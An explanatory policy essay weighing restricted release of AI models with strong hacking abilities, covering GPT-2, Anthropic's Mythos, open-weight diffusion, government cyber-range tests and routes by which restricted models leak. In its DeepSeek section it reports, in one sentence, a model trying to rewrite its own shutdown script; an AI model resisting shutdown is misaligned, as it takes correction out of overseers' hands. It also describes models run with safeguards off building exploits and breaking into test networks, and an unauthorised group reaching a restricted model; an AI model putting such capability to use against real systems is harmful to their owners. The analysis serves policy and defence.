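# Is restricted release the most practical response to dangerous AI capabilities? What experts argue

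## What restricted release is, and the argument for it

Restricted release means giving an AI model only to selected users, or giving it to the public only with its riskiest functions blocked. AI developers use it when a model could do serious harm if misused, for instance by breaking into computer networks. It lies between keeping the model inside the company and publishing it for anyone to download. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, tried an early form in 2019 with its text generator GPT-2. In April 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released a model with strong hacking skills only to about 50 organisations, and OpenAI did something similar a week later.

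Supporters of restricted release seldom call it safe, because models leak, rivals catch up, and a restriction may delay the spread of a capability by only months. They argue that the other policies are worse. Opponents reply that restriction keeps good tools from the people who defend ordinary systems and concentrates power in a few companies. Some think it does far too little about the danger.

### Four options and what each one controls

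A developer with a finished model can withhold it, give it to selected users, let the public use it on the developer's servers with safeguards, or publish the model itself. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023) arranged release methods into six levels, from "fully closed" to "fully open". Each step toward openness makes a system easier for outsiders to audit but harder to control.

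A developer that doesn't release a model keeps full control of it. Google's image generator Imagen and DeepMind's language model Gopher were initially unreleased, and outsiders could judge them only by what the companies chose to show. Axios reported in November 2026, based on more than two dozen sources, that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe the companies can safely release their most capable internal models (relayed by Parekh, 2026, in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*). Part of the debate inside the companies is about whether to train new ones at all.

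When a developer releases a model only to selected users, its control over them depends largely on where the model runs. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer can monitor how people use it and cut off their access. If users receive a copy of the model file instead, the developer has to rely mostly on their promises. Solaiman considers gating unreliable for downloadable systems, because researchers share things within their own circles without the developer seeing, though it still creates a barrier. Hosting leaves gaps too, since an approved user can share a password or a screen.

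Public hosted access opens the model to the public and relies on refusals of harmful requests, filters, and monitoring to prevent misuse. The developer can still limit how many queries an account makes and tighten the rules later. However, it knows much less about who its users are, and Solaiman notes that even people who can only send queries have ways to attack a system. Public hosted access also counts as restricted release if the developer blocks the riskiest functions for the public.

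When a developer releases a model with open weights, it gives up control of the model. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers that make up a trained model. Once they are public, anyone can download, run and change them, including to remove the safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies. Hardware still limits who can run the largest models, because they do not fit on ordinary computers. The benefit is that outside researchers can study the model properly.

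Solaiman's scale also has a level for staged release, a restricted release that the developer plans to widen over time. This is perhaps better seen as a timetable than as a level, since a developer can move through any of the other levels in stages. A leak can end the restriction early. In 2022 Stability AI opened hosted access to its image generator Stable Diffusion, planning to publish the weights afterwards, but they leaked 12 days later.

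*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) sets out the theory behind hosting. A developer can let people use a trained model in limited ways without giving them a file they can copy. Shevlane calls this structured access and contrasts it with selective disclosure, where the developer publishes some information and withholds the rest. Selective disclosure works badly for a technology with both good and bad uses, because withholding information can't block the bad uses while leaving the good ones available. Microsoft researchers had this problem with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose replies were often offensive. They published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users could generate nothing without that code, but those who found a substitute online could use the model without restriction.

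Structured access needs two kinds of control. Use controls determine who may use the model and for what. For example, a developer that does not want its model to give medical diagnoses could vet users and turn away anyone who plans to use it that way, instead of removing medical text from the training data. Modification and reproduction controls stop people from escaping the rules by retraining the model or building their own version. One way to build a version is distillation, or training a new model on the original's outputs. A developer that hosts the model can make this harder by limiting how many queries users can make. Shevlane's early example was GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. OpenAI sorted uses into generally safe, forbidden and case-by-case, and it could monitor traffic and block people who broke the rules.

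An obvious objection is that restricted release puts power in the developer's hands. Shevlane answers that governments or independent bodies could set the rules for access. A more contentious reply is that open publication doesn't spread power the way democracy does, because it lets people use a model as they like but gives nobody a say over how others use it. That seems right, but it supports public control over access, and in April 2026 the companies chose the users themselves.

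### GPT-2, the 2019 precedent

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The company had trained the model to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text, and it could write coherent paragraphs. OpenAI published a version with 124 million parameters but withheld the full model, which had 1.5 billion. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) gave "concerns about malicious applications" as the reason. The main fear was that people would use the model to produce convincing fake news in bulk.

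In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, Howard (2019) described a largely negative reaction among researchers in language processing. Some said that GPT-2 was nothing special and that OpenAI wanted media attention.

After its initial refusal, OpenAI released the model in stages, with a 355-million-parameter version in May, a 774-million-parameter version in August and the full model in November. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, counts 264 days from the announcement to the release of the largest weights. According to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a Stanford report, the purpose was to allow time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adjust.

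OpenAI's research partners used the time to study GPT-2. Cornell researchers asked people to rate the credibility of its text on a ten-point scale. The May version scored 6.07, the August version 6.72 and the full model 6.91, and OpenAI treated the small final increase as a reason to release the full model. A terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI also built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's text. In August it had estimated that a detector would probably need at least 99.9% accuracy to be useful, so the detector was still inadequate when OpenAI released the weights. Still, OpenAI's closing note reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

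By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2 themselves. That month, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues released the weights of a copy of the full model they had made at Brown University, described in *OpenGPT-2*, over two months before OpenAI released the original. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, a student described another attempt, in which much of the trouble came from badly documented chips and software. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's full report, records two student replications, one published and the other withheld. Restraint also spread a little. The Allen Institute for AI staged the release of its own text generator, Grover, and the startup AI21 Labs published only a small version of its model.

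Reactions at the time were lukewarm. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the intent but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, said the field would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was producing one. GPT-2 looks harmless today. Nature's *Too dangerous to release*, from May 2026, remarks that it could complete rudimentary sentences. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* concludes that the feared harms did not occur, probably in part because alternatives were already available. It also concludes that the industry stopped withholding models and instead tested them and added safeguards before launch.

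The absence of misuse is weak evidence either way, because it is consistent with the delay having worked and with the delay having been unnecessary. The replications are firmer evidence, since a few university researchers needed only about six months to match a leading laboratory. By Shevlane's standard, GPT-2 was never a case of structured access, because OpenAI chose which files to publish but had no control over them afterwards.

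### April 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The model finds vulnerabilities (weaknesses in software) and writes exploits (programs that take advantage of them). Instead of releasing it publicly, Anthropic set up Project Glasswing, which lets chosen organisations use the model for defence. The Decoder reported that the company named eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and gave more than 40 other organisations access to scan critical software. Anthropic also committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

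Anthropic intended a staged release. It planned to test the necessary safeguards on a less dangerous model before making Mythos-class models broadly available. It released a public version, Fable 5, on 9 June, but according to Privacy International's *Collateral Damage*, a US government order led Anthropic to withdraw it three days later.

A week after the Mythos announcement, OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber, which The Tribune described as a variant of its flagship model trained for defensive security work and limited to vetted users. Fortune (2026) had already relayed an Axios report on 10 April that OpenAI was working on an advanced security system for a phased rollout to a small group of partners, which suggests that OpenAI was not simply copying Anthropic.

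Nature asked outside experts whether other companies would also restrict releases. Helen Toner, who leads the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University and once sat on OpenAI's board, expected Mythos to be "the first in a series rather than a one-off". Vasilios Mavroudis, an AI-safety researcher at the Alan Turing Institute in London, also expected other providers to adopt the strategy. His reason is the main argument for restricted release: defenders and attackers can use the same model to look for the same flaws, and attackers may benefit first if everyone gets it on the same day.

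### The argument in six premises

Spelled out in full, the case for restricted release needs more than that. It comes to six premises:

1. **The capability is dangerous.** In an attacker's hands the model adds serious harm beyond what people could already do with existing tools. This added harm is the model's marginal risk.
2. **Others will get it anyway.** Capabilities spread to actors who did not first develop them, by one route or another. This spread is diffusion.
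3. **Leaks are slow or partial enough that restriction still delays attackers.** Leakage is the part of diffusion that comes from the restricted model itself, through theft, unauthorised access or distillation.
4. **Defenders use the time.** They get a head start, a period in which they have the capability and attackers do not, and they fix things during it.
5. **The delay falls on attackers more than on defenders.** Attackers do not find a substitute, meaning another model or tool good enough for the same task, sooner than the defenders whom the restriction shuts out.
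6. **Exclusion costs less than open release would.** The people without access lose something, but less than the public would lose from attackers with the open model.

The conclusion is that restricted release is the best feasible option, though not a safe one.

The first premise is a reason not to publish the weights. The second is a reason not to withhold the model permanently, because the developer would give up its defensive uses and gain only the time until a rival arrives. The remaining premises depend on that time being long enough and used well enough. Faster spread of the capability by other routes would strengthen premise 2 but weaken premises 3 to 5, because it would shorten that time.

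Commey's paper is largely about premise 5, which is easy to overlook. A state agency or a well-funded criminal group might steal a restricted model's weights, distil the model, buy access through an intermediary or switch to a comparable foreign model. A defender with few resources often cannot do any of these, so the restriction can delay defenders longer than attackers. Commey compares four policies: controlled access, a defender-first window followed by public release, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with minimal restrictions. Project Glasswing, as Anthropic first described it, resembles the defender-first window, except that Anthropic promised broad availability, not the release of weights.

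The number of experts who accept the six premises is unknown. No one seems to have asked a defined sample of experts, by survey or structured elicitation, which release policy they prefer. The closest evidence is a survey result, cited by Solaiman, that about half of researchers in natural language processing held professionals ethically responsible for misuse of systems they release. That question was about responsibility rather than release policy, and researchers answered it years before Mythos. The 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI had 2,778 respondents, but they were asked for forecasts, including the chance that AI causes human extinction.

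The remaining evidence consists of papers and named statements. *Beyond the Binary*, a report from February 2026, favours a tiered system in which a model's demonstrated safety and its risk in context decide how open its weights should be. The people who write such papers are not a random sample. In statements to the press, Toner and Mavroudis predicted that other companies would restrict their models, but this does not mean they endorse it.

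### Is the capability dangerous?

The most careful public test of premise 1 is *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (11 June 2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. It separates finding a vulnerability from exploiting one. An attacker has to do both, and the evidence for the two skills was quite different.

Mythos Preview is a real jump in the ability to exploit software vulnerabilities. Epoch AI merged about fifteen security benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model builds exploits, into a single index. Mythos Preview scored about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5. Epoch AI says some observers saw no difference between the two models because some tests used an early version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5, and because both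 models scored near the maximum on several benchmarks. In Anthropic's own tests on a set of Firefox vulnerabilities, its previous model, Opus 4.6, produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181.

The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of recorded vulnerabilities rated high or critical was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing also brought a great deal of money, and the same spending on an older model might have turned up many of the same flaws. The security startup AISLE claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the vulnerabilities that Anthropic showcased. In curl, a code library that people had already searched with several AI tools, Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no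 evidence that it beat the earlier tools. Epoch AI thinks the model is very good at finding flaws but that its predecessors were too. Its advantage here lies more in raising fewer false alarms and judging which flaws are serious.

This split matters less for premise 1 than it might seem. If earlier models could already find flaws, the scarcer skill was turning a flaw into a working attack, which is where Mythos Preview improved most. Epoch AI thinks wide availability would probably force defenders to patch much faster to prevent a large rise in successful attacks.

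Ciaran Martin, who used to run the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, is calmer about it. He told Nature that Mythos seemed to be "a rapid acceleration of AI capabilities". In Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic's unreleased AI model* he called it a big deal but "unlikely to prove to be the end of the world". He is cautious partly because of how the model was tested. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that had early access, found that the model succeeded at 73% of expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could do before April 2025. The institute also tests how far models can carry an attack on simulated computer networks called cyber ranges. Mythos Preview completed one of them, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, and every other model failed each time. But Martin compared the result to a forward scoring against the worst goalkeeper in the world, because the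 targets in the institute's tests had almost no defences.

He also argued that incentives favour predicting calamity, because organisations rarely lose money by doing so. Peter Swire, a cybersecurity professor at Georgia Tech, made a similar point about security vendors. He said that a large fraction of his colleagues saw Mythos as "pretty much what was expected", though this is only his impression of the field. Swire still agreed with Epoch AI that attackers will find it easier to turn a known flaw into a working exploit.

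So a moderate form of premise 1 holds for Mythos Preview. The model makes a hard part of an attack much easier, but none of these tests measures how much damage it would do to well-defended systems. Outsiders may find the next model harder to judge. A company that restricts a model also limits who can check whether the restriction was necessary. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, September 2026) reports that Anthropic left the institute out of its pre-release tests for the first time.

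Epoch AI's estimate also roughly indicates how long such a restriction can matter. If new models only follow the old trend, they will reach Mythos Preview's level around November 2026, or between July 2026 and May 2027 on the wider interval.

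## Is the spread of dangerous capabilities inevitable, and how fast is it?

When people call the spread of AI capabilities inevitable, they may mean that some rival laboratory will match a given model, that everyone will eventually have an equivalent, or that everyone will have one soon. The case for restricted release depends on which of these is true. If only two or three large companies develop a capability and all of them restrict it, they could keep it from attackers for years. Restriction stops working once anyone can download an equivalent, so how long it helps depends on how fast the capability spreads.

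The evidence that rivals catch up is very strong. The evidence on how fast capabilities spread is fairly good for hacking but thin for most other dangers. Whether everyone gets a capability depends partly on what a few companies decide to publish, so "inevitable" isn't quite the right word for its spread.

### Why capabilities spread

The most general cause is the falling price of training a model to a fixed level of performance. Chips get cheaper for the same amount of computation, and researchers find training methods that need less of it. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) distinguish two consequences. The access effect is that more actors can afford the old level of performance, and the performance effect is that each actor can reach a higher level on the same budget. Suppose a capability costs $100 million to train this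 year and $50 million next year. Next year, a company with $50 million can train a model with that capability, and a company that still spends $100 million can train a better one.

The efficiency gains that spread a capability also tend to keep the biggest spenders ahead, so those companies usually encounter new dangers first. This is only partly reassuring, because an attacker just needs a model that is good enough for the target, and an older level of capability stays dangerous until defenders have fixed the weaknesses it can exploit.

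When rivals are only months apart, falling costs are at most part of the explanation. Laboratories also work on similar methods at the same time and learn from what others publish. The researchers who copied GPT-2 in 2019 could follow OpenAI's own description of the model.

Moonshot AI, a Beijing company that publishes its models' weights, greatly improved its model's ability to exploit software flaws in about three months without training a new base model. It released Kimi K3 in July 2026 and Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October. According to Moonshot's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the newer model is Kimi K3 with much more post-training, the later stage of training in which a developer improves a model's skills, often by rewarding it for completing tasks. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that, on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real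 software flaws, Kimi K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks and an unreleased version of K3.1 Pro solved 90.5%.

According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot also traced the increase in hacking skill to security-related text in the general training data and security tasks in post-training. Maier concludes that nobody had trained the model to hack on purpose, which seems hard to reconcile with the security tasks. But when Moonshot removed the security-related data from both stages and kept the ordinary coding material, the score only fell to 81%. If the same is true for other developers, training a model to program very well also makes it fairly good at hacking. That seems to deserve more attention than the falling price of chips, because few AI companies would stop training their models to program.

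Better software can also make up for some of a model's weaknesses. A model that works as an agent needs a harness, the program that gives it tools and files and lets it try again after a mistake, and one company's harness can run another company's model. Moonshot, for example, ran most of its tests of K3.1 Pro inside Anthropic's Claude Code. The startup AISLE claims that small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased. Recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in a large body of code, so this doesn't show that a small model could have replaced Mythos Preview. But it suggests that a patient operator could do some of the same work with software that feeds a weak model the right pieces of code.

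### How far behind are they?

OpenAI took about three weeks to come close to Mythos Preview in public tests. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) describes a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in which models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. GPT-5.5 completed the attack in 2 of 10 runs and Mythos Preview in 3 of 10. No earlier model had completed it. Ten runs is a small sample, and Epoch AI's warning about early versions of Mythos Preview may apply. Still, OpenAI could hardly have built GPT-5.5 in the three weeks after Mythos Preview was announced, so it must already have been working toward the same capability.

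GPT-5.5 gave the capability to one more company, though, and OpenAI kept the power to monitor and block its users. Some sceptics point out, as Epoch AI notes, that its launch caused no cyber catastrophe, and infer that people should worry less about Mythos. But OpenAI's control over access may also explain why no catastrophe followed. The time open-weight models take to catch up is therefore the more important number, because nobody keeps that kind of control over a model once its weights are published.

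Epoch AI has measured this lag for AI in general. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (2026), Edwards and Emberson compared models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, they took the best open model and found the last date when the best closed model was no better, within the margin of error. That date was four months earlier on average. Epoch AI had previously found an average lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

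The estimated lag depends heavily on how the margin of error is treated. Edwards and Emberson recalculated the index many times on random resamples of the benchmark scores, and counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the older closed model in at least 5% of those recalculations. This standard is generous, and noisier scores make it easier to meet. When they required the open model's actual score to be higher, the lag grew to six months. They also point out that closed laboratories sometimes hold back their best models, in which case the true gap is larger than the measured one.

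AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, covers only hacking. AISI tested two open models from Chinese companies, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, giving each model five attempts at each of 70 narrow tasks, such as taking apart a program or breaking a weak code. Eighteen tasks suited people with a technical background but little security experience, and eight usually needed an expert with at least ten years of it. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months before it, and V4-Pro about as well as one from five months before it.

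AISI also ran the models on its cyber ranges. On the 32-step range, called The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI put the overall lag at 4 to 7 months. For open models released between January and September 2025, the lag was 6 to 10 months.

The upper end of that estimate slightly understates DeepSeek's lag. On The Last Ones, V4-Pro did worse than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not at the frontier even at release, so V4-Pro was more than seven months behind on that test. AISI gives the ranges less weight than the narrow tasks because it has fewer ranges, and because a model can get stuck on one for lack of either hacking skill or long-term planning.

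The lag grew slightly in Epoch AI's measurements but shrank in AISI's. The two organizations measured different skills in different ways, and AISI's newer figure rests on only two models, so neither trend is very firm. AISI warned that its result could not be used to predict whether open models would repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

### Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro

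The first sign was that they would not, at least not quickly. AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 in July, shortly before Moonshot published the weights. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two main tests. One used 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. The best models turned about 20 of them into the most serious kind of exploit, which lets an attacker run any code on the target, while Kimi K3 did so with none. In the other test, The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest US models.

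The Decoder suggested as a possible explanation that Kimi K3 may have learned from Claude's answers, from which Anthropic's filters remove advanced hacking. However, Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts, about three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it.

K3.1 Pro followed in October. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, compared it with Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June. AISI tested both models on three new ranges with stronger security than The Last Ones. Faisal (2026) describes the test design in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*. Both models had the same tools and no internet connection. AISI switched off the safeguards on Mythos 5 and used K3.1 Pro as Moonshot offered it.

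| Range | Conditions | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing Life | The model starts inside a small company network with antivirus on every machine | 3 of 10 attempts complete; step 20 of 23 on average | 2 of 10 complete; step 19 on average |
| Doing Life Advanced | The model starts outside, with no passwords and one deliberately vulnerable website to attack | 1 of 10 complete | None complete; step 21 of 23 at best |
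| Zero Energy | AISI planted no route in, and a security review found none | None of 12 | None of 12 |

K3.1 Pro's three successes against the other model's two are too few to show that it is better at hacking. A model that succeeds in three of ten attempts might have a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. "Comparable" is the right word, though either model could in fact be better. A firmer finding is that K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks, so AISI did not have to trick or modify it.

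AISI's new tests also did not separately measure exploit development, the skill that first made Mythos Preview stand out and the one at which Kimi K3 failed badly in July. Moonshot's own test suggests that K3.1 Pro is far better at this than K3, but Moonshot has an interest in the result, and its test differs from the one AISI and CAISI used. An independent test of K3.1 Pro on the V8 vulnerabilities would resolve much of this uncertainty.

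Meanwhile, the leading models had improved. A week earlier, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) had reported that two OpenAI models, with their safeguards off, broke into the hardest range in every run they completed. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time. The fastest successful run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), which adds that a setup error had given the model a head start and that no security team was watching the network.

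This is roughly what Pilz, Heim and Brown would predict. By the time open models reached the June level of hacking, the best closed models could do something that no open model in AISI's tests could. General benchmarks hide this difference. GPT-6 Astra solved Zero Energy and K3.1 Pro did not, but K3.1 Pro scored higher on an overall index compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, as Franzen (2026) reports in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*. Anyone who judged the hacking gap by that index would have concluded that it had closed.

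Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open models to match today's best closed models in 2027, according to the journalist Alexander Martin (2026) in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*. That fits the measured lag of four to seven months. GPT-6 Astra was available by October 2026, so open models would match it between February and May 2027. Some experts conclude that governments should use that time to harden ordinary systems.

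### What a gap between release dates leaves out

These lags depend on which release dates are compared. AISI counted about four and a half months from Mythos 5 in June to K3.1 Pro in October. But Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, and Epoch AI judged Mythos 5 only a modest improvement on it in hacking benchmarks. Moonshot promised to publish the weights of K3.1 Pro by 4 November, almost seven months after the April announcement. The longer figure is probably better for judging Anthropic's restriction, although using it assumes that Mythos Preview would have done about as well as Mythos 5 on the new ranges.

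Not everyone can run a published model, either. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, the weights take up 2.8 terabytes, which would fill the memory of 35 Nvidia H100 chips and leave no room to run the model. Compression might halve the memory needed for the weights. A state agency or a large criminal group can afford such a machine, but a teenager working alone can't.

Most attackers would rent access instead, which makes an attack very cheap. AISI calculated that a full-length attempt on one of its ranges cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro got less far in its attempt, so these prices are not directly comparable. But V4-Pro was also much cheaper than Opus 4.5 on narrow tasks that both could always solve, at $0.28 per task compared with $12.50. AISI used the developers' list prices but ran the open models elsewhere,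 so the real costs may differ.

Each successful attack with K3.1 Pro cost about $42, not counting the failed runs, which were the majority. If a failed run costs as much as a successful one, an attacker would spend about $140 per success on Doing Life and about $420 on the harder version. Neither sum would deter an attacker. However, a hosting company can see what its renters do and can cut them off, if it monitors them.

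In its tests, AISI also did some of the work that a human attacker would have to do. It chose the target, set up the agent and supplied a standard collection of hacking tools. In The Last Ones and Doing Life, the model began inside the network, which real attackers first have to break into. A beginner who downloads K3.1 Pro has none of this help. But a skilled operator might get more out of an open model than AISI did. In July, AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, and it thinks it slightly underestimated them.

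The largest omission is live defence. No one investigated alerts or shut down compromised machines on AISI's networks, and the model faced no penalty for setting off an alarm. Both Doing Life ranges contained a planted path to the goal, and none of the new ranges included cloud services, which many companies rely on. AISI says that success on the two Doing Life ranges doesn't show that a model could break into a well-defended network.

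Together, these gaps probably make the practical lag longer than the measured one, especially for unskilled attackers targeting well-run organisations. But the measured lag may be about right for a skilled group attacking one of the many small firms that have antivirus software but nobody watching the logs.

### Publishing weights is a choice

The argument that everyone will get dangerous capabilities rests mainly on published weights, but companies can choose not to publish them, and few near the frontier do. The open models that AISI has singled out since July come from three Chinese developers, Z.ai (which makes GLM), DeepSeek and Moonshot. If those three stopped publishing, the open-weight lag would grow, perhaps by a lot, even while their hosted models kept improving. Other companies might take their place, since a strong free model is a good way for a newcomer to get attention.

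DeepSeek, which is based in Hangzhou, has now set conditions for itself. On 3 December 2026 it published a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risk. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation and loss of control, as Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) reports. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) gives a fuller account. DeepSeek says it remains committed to open weights, but it will approve hosted service and publication separately, so it may offer a model online and still keep the weights. For each of the four risks, it compares the new model with the strongest model that anyone can download and with the leading closed models:

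- **L1:** The model is weaker than the strongest open model. DeepSeek can publish the weights under its standard procedures.
- **L2:** The model matches or beats the strongest open model but is weaker than the leading closed ones. DeepSeek must reduce the risks, test the model without its external filters, consider a phased rollout and get approval from its ethics committee.
- **L3:** The model matches or beats the leading closed models. DeepSeek can publish only if its analysis documents a safety margin below the thresholds it regards as critical.

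The test without filters is the most useful part. DeepSeek's filters run on its servers and don't come with the downloaded weights, so testing with them on would reveal little about a published model. A week earlier, Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, had found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the filters and 12% of the time with them.

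One weakness of the tiers is that a model's tier depends on what other companies have released. If Moonshot publishes a stronger model, DeepSeek's next model can drop from L2 to L1 without being any safer. This marginal-risk reasoning is defensible, because a model weaker than one already public adds little harm. But it lets the least cautious of the leading companies set the standard for the others.

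Moonshot also has a rule that compares its models with others. According to Maier, the company doesn't want open weights to advance the absolute frontier of hacking ability, so it removed the security data before releasing K3.1 Pro. Moonshot says the model remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months, but outsiders can't check this because the comparison depends on the company's internal test. Removing the data lowered K3.1 Pro's score on that test by 9.5 points, to 81%. DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test, so the removal kept rather little hacking ability from anyone.

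Rules like these could make restricted release work slightly better than it would alone. Both companies compare their models with closed models that are already available. If the closed laboratories hold back their strongest models, the standard for comparison is lower, and the stricter conditions apply to a new open model sooner. This is an inference from the rules' wording, and nobody has yet seen it happen.

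It also depends on the companies following their own rules. DeepSeek relies on expert judgement, with no fixed numerical limits, and has not promised to publish its full safety analysis for the strongest models. Its ethics committee has at least seven members, including management, product and operations staff as well as safety and legal staff, with outside experts invited when needed. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, writes that it is not yet clear whether AI companies will strictly enforce such commitments, especially when safety conflicts with commercial interests. DeepSeek's handling of its first L3 model will be better evidence of whether it follows its rules than the policy document is.

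### Could governments change the pace?

Restricting access to chips is the obvious way to try to slow the spread. Moonshot attributes the gains in K3.1 Pro to much more computing power in post-training, so a company with fewer chips would presumably have improved its model more slowly. Constantin reports that in July the White House accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips. If the accusation is true, US export controls did not stop Kimi K3, but they may still have delayed it or made it more expensive. Nobody can observe how good the model would have been without them. Such controls also weaken as training costs fall, because each year a company needs fewer chips to reach the same level. Chip controls are therefore more likely to lengthen the lag than to prevent the spread. A longer lag would still help restricted release, since three more months would extend a seven-month lag by nearly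 half.

Bans on foreign models look less promising. A US ban on Chinese open models would bind companies that obey the law, including those that use the models for defence, while an attacker could keep using a downloaded copy. The ban might help by stopping American hosting companies from renting the models out, but an attacker could rent from a host abroad.

The Chinese government has more leverage over this route than the US government does, because it could order the companies that publish the strongest weights to stop. But the order would apply only to future models, and K3.1 Pro has already been available to download since November.

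## How restricted capabilities leak

Rivals can develop a dangerous capability themselves, but outsiders can also take it from a restricted model. They may use the hosted model without permission, steal its weights, train another model on its outputs, or learn something the developer wanted to keep secret. News reports tend to call all of these leaks or breaches, but unauthorised access is the only one a developer can fully shut off after it happens.

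| What escapes | What the outsider gains | What the developer can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Use of the hosted model for as long as the access lasts | Cut the outsider off |
| Weights | The whole model, with no monitoring and with safeguards that can be removed | Nothing, because nobody can recall the copies |
| Behaviour | Some of the model's abilities, in another model (distillation) | Block further copying, but not take back the outputs already collected |
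| Knowledge | A training method, or a software flaw that the model found | Fix the flaw, but not make anyone forget a method |

Unauthorised access can also lead to the other kinds of leak. An intruder who uses a model for two weeks can save its answers and the flaws it finds, and keep both after losing access.

### Unauthorised access to Mythos Preview

A handful of people in a private Discord chat began using Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced it. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relays the details from Bloomberg, which broke the story about two weeks later. One member's work as a contractor for Anthropic gave the group part of the access it needed. The group then guessed where the model was hosted, using information that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training startup. It had used the model continuously and still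 had access when Bloomberg reported on it, but had not attacked anyone.

Anthropic said it was "investigating a report claiming unauthorized access" through a contractor's systems. It had found no evidence that its own core systems were affected, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. AI Pulse's *White House Suspected of China Link in Anthropic AI Export Restrictions* (2026) reports that the group lost access after two weeks. Anthropic does not seem to have published its findings.

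So the restriction failed on its first day, though in the most reversible way and apparently without harm. It is more worrying that a reporter, not Anthropic, discovered the group. In *Anthropic’s Mythos breach was humiliating* (Hart, 2026), the security researcher Lukasz Olejnik points out that Anthropic can "log and track model use", so it had the means to notice. The group avoided security tasks partly because they might have alerted the company. Monitoring may therefore have deterred the worst uses even though it failed to detect the intrusion, but an intruder with more serious aims might have taken the risk.

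David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak was "bound to happen", because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. Even if each authorised person had only a one-in-1,000 chance of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one leak would be about 10% with 100 people and about 95% with 3,000. Restricted release is meant to help defenders, but each defender who gets access makes a leak more likely.

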